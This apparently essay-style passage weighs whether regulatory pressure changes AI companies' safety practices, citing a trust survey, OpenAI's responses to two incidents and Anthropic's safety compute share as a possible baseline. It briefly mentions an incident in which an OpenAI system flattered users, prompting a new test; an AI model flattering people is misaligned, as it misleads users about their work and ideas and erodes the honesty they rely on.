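Four in five people surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent checks. A company might therefore gain trust from a certificate without making its product more reliable, which would leave people's trust less well matched to the product's reliability than before.

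The two incidents are the best evidence that pressure can change companies' practices as well as their paperwork. OpenAI added a test for flattery after the first and broadened its monitoring after the second. It acted on the flattery within days, before the EU's duties applied, because millions of users could see the problem. But both changes dealt with failures that had already embarrassed the company, so they don't show that pressure leads companies to study failures the public hasn't noticed.

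Spending figures from before and after the laws took effect would be better evidence. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute could serve as a baseline, since it comes from July 2026, just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If the company published the same figure for several months of 2027, along with the number of staff who write compliance reports, outsiders could see which had grown. They could also compare work on failures the laws cover with work on failures the laws leave out, since legal pressure should mainly increase the first.
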